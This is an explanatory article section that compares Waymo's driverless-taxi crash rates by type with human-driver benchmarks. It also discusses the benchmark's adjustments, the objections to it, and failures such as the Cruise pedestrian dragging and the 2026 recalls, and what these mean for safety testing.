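The left-turn result is less certain than the rear-end one. The language model chose the right crash type in 74% of the cases Jang could check, but the reports contain no information for checking whether it identified turns across a path correctly. Jang therefore also counted every crash in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. These crashes still made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, but the driverless share was no longer lower after Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which automated vehicles drive.

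An earlier study suggests the opposite. Jang reports that Abdel-Aty and Ding found in 2024 that automated vehicles were about twice as likely as human-driven ones to have an accident when turning, and five times as likely at dawn or dusk. Abdel-Aty and Ding's data included cars with driver assistance, and they compared the odds of an accident in matched conditions, so the two results can't be compared directly.

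The small share of left-turn crashes could also be partly due to route planning that avoids such turns.

### Waymo's crash rates by type

Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares the number of crashes in which anyone was hurt, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The last column allows for chance in Waymo's counts but treats the human benchmark as exact.

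| Crash type | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90% to over 99% |
| Sideways, between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69% to 91% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37% to 73% |
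| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |
| All others | 20 | 3 | 85% | 56% to 97% |

Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, about 183 instead of 1,024. (The table doesn't add up to these totals because the published list omits some crash types.) Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's total and about a sixth of the benchmark's. They are still less frequent than among human drivers, but their share is larger because other types fell much further.

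The reductions have been stable. In a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

Waymo also counts crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle. By that measure, two types of crash show no statistically significant improvement. There were 9 head-on crashes, compared with 13 expected, and 19 secondary crashes, compared with 30 expected. Both results are plausible. For example, a car about to be hit head-on by a driver on the wrong side of the road may have no room to get out of the way.

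### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark starts from police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the areas where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.

The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's record always counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the crash rate would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

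The last step affects the injury figures most. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo multiplies the human rate by 1/0.68, or 1.47. Without this adjustment, the overall reduction would fall from 82% to 74%, and the reduction in front-to-rear crashes from 48% to 23%. The airbag figures have no such adjustment and also show an overall reduction of 82%, so the overall result doesn't depend on it. The front-to-rear result partly depends on it, though the airbag figures still show 41% fewer of those crashes.

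### Independent checks, objections and replies

Teoh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without Waymo's adjustment. They counted 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Smart Cities Dive reports rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction. Given the random variation in a count of 64, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 60% and 76%. For injury crashes, Auto Service World reports rates of 0.28 for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers.

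The results by crash type agree with those of the other studies. Waymo's taxis rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. They had single-vehicle crashes 85% less often.

Results varied more by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two figures cover different crash severities and periods, but part of the gap probably comes from location. Teoh and colleagues compared the taxis with drivers across the whole urban area, including quiet suburbs, while Waymo's benchmark gives extra weight to the busy streets where its taxis operate.

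One objection to comparing Waymo with the average human driver is that the average includes drunk drivers and old cars, which makes it too easy to beat. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The age of the cars explains little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

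Another objection is that driverless taxis are often empty, so there is nobody inside to hurt. Jang found no passengers in 52% of driverless crashes. Among the more serious crashes, somebody was hurt in 14% of those with an empty vehicle and 44% of those with passengers, compared with 66% for human drivers. Jang estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the difference in severity. Waymo replies that its count includes people outside the taxi, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board. The airbag argument is convincing for the overall reduction, but the injury figures probably still overstate the difference somewhat.

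Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone, so it groups fatal crashes with those causing serious injuries. It reports three such crashes, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected. The comparison also excludes freeways, where some of the taxis' most serious software faults of 2026 appeared.

IIHS doesn't consider the present reporting system good enough to monitor a large expansion of automated fleets. Reading every description by hand took three researchers and won't be possible as fleets grow.

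### Failures that fit no crash type

The worst-known failure of a driverless taxi began as somebody else's crash. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit the pedestrian too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the person underneath, and dragged them about 6 m. Cruise later explained that its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. Teoh and colleagues name this crash as one of two that were enough to shut down a company's automated-driving programme. (The other was in 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian.)

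A pedestrian category would have prompted a test of whether the taxi could avoid someone who suddenly appeared in front of it, but not of what the taxi did after hitting them, because most such tests end at the collision. Kusano and colleagues have groups for what follows an earlier collision, but only for road users travelling along the road, such as cars and cyclists. A thrown pedestrian might fall under "miscellaneous circumstances", their heading for abnormal events. To find the fault, a tester would have had to ask what the software does after an impact if it doesn't know what it has hit.

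The main cases of 2026 differed in that most came to light without a serious crash. In June, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that several of the incidents happened in San Francisco and Phoenix, and that every recalled vehicle had the software fault.

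*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November. The vehicles had trouble with police hand signals, and some had entered closed freeway lanes. The closed-lane incidents suggest that the June recall hadn't fixed the whole problem, much as the first recall over school buses hadn't.

Automated vehicles have also had trouble with floods and fallen wires, which hardly appear in crash tables. Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta because its taxis couldn't handle flooding, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). In San Francisco, Cruise vehicles drove through warning tape and into fallen trolleybus cables after a storm in March 2023. The power cut there in December 2025 left Waymo taxis blocking streets.

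The table shows which crash type comes closest to each failure and what would have led a developer to test for it. In the last row's crash, a Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating.

| Failure | Nearest type in the 2007 typology | What would have prompted a test |
|---|---|---|
| Dragging a pedestrian after an impact | Pedestrian, for the first contact only | Analysis of what the software does after a collision |
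| Entering closed freeway lanes | Hitting an object, if the taxi hit a barrier | The competency of getting through roadworks |
| Moving off against a police officer's signal | A crossing-path type, if a crash followed | The competency of obeying an officer |
| Driving into a flood | Non-collision incident | The weather limits of the operational design domain |
| Driving into fallen wires | Hitting an object | Analysis of thin objects that sensors may miss |
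| Many taxis stopping at once | None | Analysis of what all the taxis depend on |
| Hitting a child in a school zone | Pedestrian | The crash type itself |

The lists of competencies would have been enough to identify the situations in two rows in advance. Roadworks and police officers are both on the list that Rao and colleagues used in 2021. Waymo may still have tested for them. A vehicle may pass a test with one closed lane and one officer but fail when the cones stand differently or the officer makes an unusual gesture.

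Floods appear in the crash records, but they are easy to overlook. Najm and colleagues count vehicles that end up in water, along with fires, among incidents without a collision. Emergency services also appear in "Sirens", one of General Motors' 44 stories, in which a police car slows down and crosses on red with its siren on, and a driver on the other road doesn't see it. Najm and colleagues filed the story under "running red light", although their analysis excluded emergency vehicles. Neither list has an entry for a car that blocks a fire engine or drives into the scene of a fire, because such incidents seldom produce a crash report.

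The stalled taxis are the hardest case for any list of scenarios to cover. Each taxi worked as its designers intended, and the problem arose only because many of them requested assistance at once. A scenario with one ego vehicle can't reproduce that, however many parameter values the tester tries.

### General Motors' "New" category

In the 1990s, General Motors' engineers reserved number 101 on their list for crashes that a new safety technology might cause.

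The definition of the "New" category includes two ways that technology could lead to new crashes. Drivers may use it to travel more easily instead of more safely, as when someone with better headlights drives faster at night. It may also replace one crash with another, as when a car brakes automatically to avoid the vehicle ahead and is hit by the vehicle behind.

Najm and colleagues couldn't count "New" crashes from the national databases, so they put that category under "other", along with General Motors' miscellaneous entry. The "other" type had 36,000 crashes in 2004, but it mixes so many kinds that the total doesn't show how common "New" crashes were.

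The reporting order supplies some of the missing data, because it identifies crashes in which automation was on. It doesn't show which of them the automation caused, and crash rates can't show that either. Suppose human drivers would have been rear-ended 100 times over a certain distance, and a driverless fleet is rear-ended 60 times. That 40% reduction could have happened in two ways. All 60 may be crashes that any car would have had, or the fleet may have avoided 60 of the 100 and added 20 by stopping where no human driver would.

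Waymo responds to concerns about unexpected stops by noting that its figures include every crash in which another vehicle hits a stopped taxi. That fairly addresses whether the taxis are safer overall, but it doesn't separate new kinds of crashes from those human drivers already have.

The figures also leave out crashes in which nothing touched the taxi. If a driver swerves around a stalled taxi and hits a cyclist, the company may have to report the crash under NHTSA's order, but it isn't counted in the comparison. Waymo excludes such cases for consistency, because police databases don't list vehicles that nobody hit and the human figures therefore omit them too. Anyone filling in General Motors' "New" category would still have to start with these cases, then check whether an attentive human driver would also have had each of the other crashes.

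### Human crash types or system faults

People who favour basing tests on human crash types can cite injury data. Of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates its taxis avoided, 389 were between vehicles at junctions and 86 involved pedestrians, and both types have long been on the crash lists. Kusano and colleagues also expect other road users to make many of the same mistakes around automated vehicles that they make around each other, as four drivers in the California data did when they ran red lights.

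Their opponents argue that a machine's own errors come from faults in the system, which can appear during any manoeuvre. A vehicle that can't interpret temporary instructions may enter a closed ramp, fail to follow a police officer's directions or drive through roadworks. The same weakness could cause all three, but a crash table would list them under different headings, if at all. Kusano and colleagues' example of late braking, which has different causes in people and machines, supports part of this argument.

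A faulty software release can also put the same weakness into a whole fleet, as the recalls of 2026 show, whereas one careless driver doesn't make others careless. Because a single update can change how a fleet fails, for better or worse, last year's figures may be a weaker guide to next year's than they are for human drivers, whose mix of crash types changes slowly.

The injury figures seem to give the first position limited support. Only three of Waymo's injury crashes fell under "all others", but the types are so broad that almost any collision fits one of them, whatever caused it. The Cruise dragging would have counted as a pedestrian crash or a secondary one, and the table would not have shown its real cause, a misclassified impact.

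The recalls don't show that system faults cause much harm. The June recall addressed a potential crash hazard, and a developer that spent all its effort on rare faults might neglect the junction crashes that injure people every day. But the injury comparison excludes freeways, so it can't be used to judge how dangerous the freeway faults were.

The low number of left-turn crashes may mean that the old categories now deserve less testing, or equally that the testing worked and dropping it could bring the crashes back. Cruise responded to its 2022 left-turn collision by rewriting its software and suspending the turn, so the record of later fleets partly reflects what developers learned from such cases.

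Separating hazards from failures resolves much of the disagreement. For hazards, human crash records remain the best guide, because the other drivers are still human. Teoh and colleagues found that automated vehicles were unlikely to be the main contributor to their crashes, so hazards probably account for most of the injuries at present. Automated vehicles could still handle these hazards better. When Waymo simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, but only 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

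Crash records from human drivers are a poor guide to how often the ego vehicle itself fails, and often to how it fails. Developers need to examine what the system has to recognise, what it assumes, and what happens when an assumption is wrong. Outsiders would need reports that give both the crash type and the fault behind it to learn how much harm these failures do. NHTSA asks for that detail when it investigates a defect, as in its letter to Tesla, but routine crash reports contain little more than the operator's own account.
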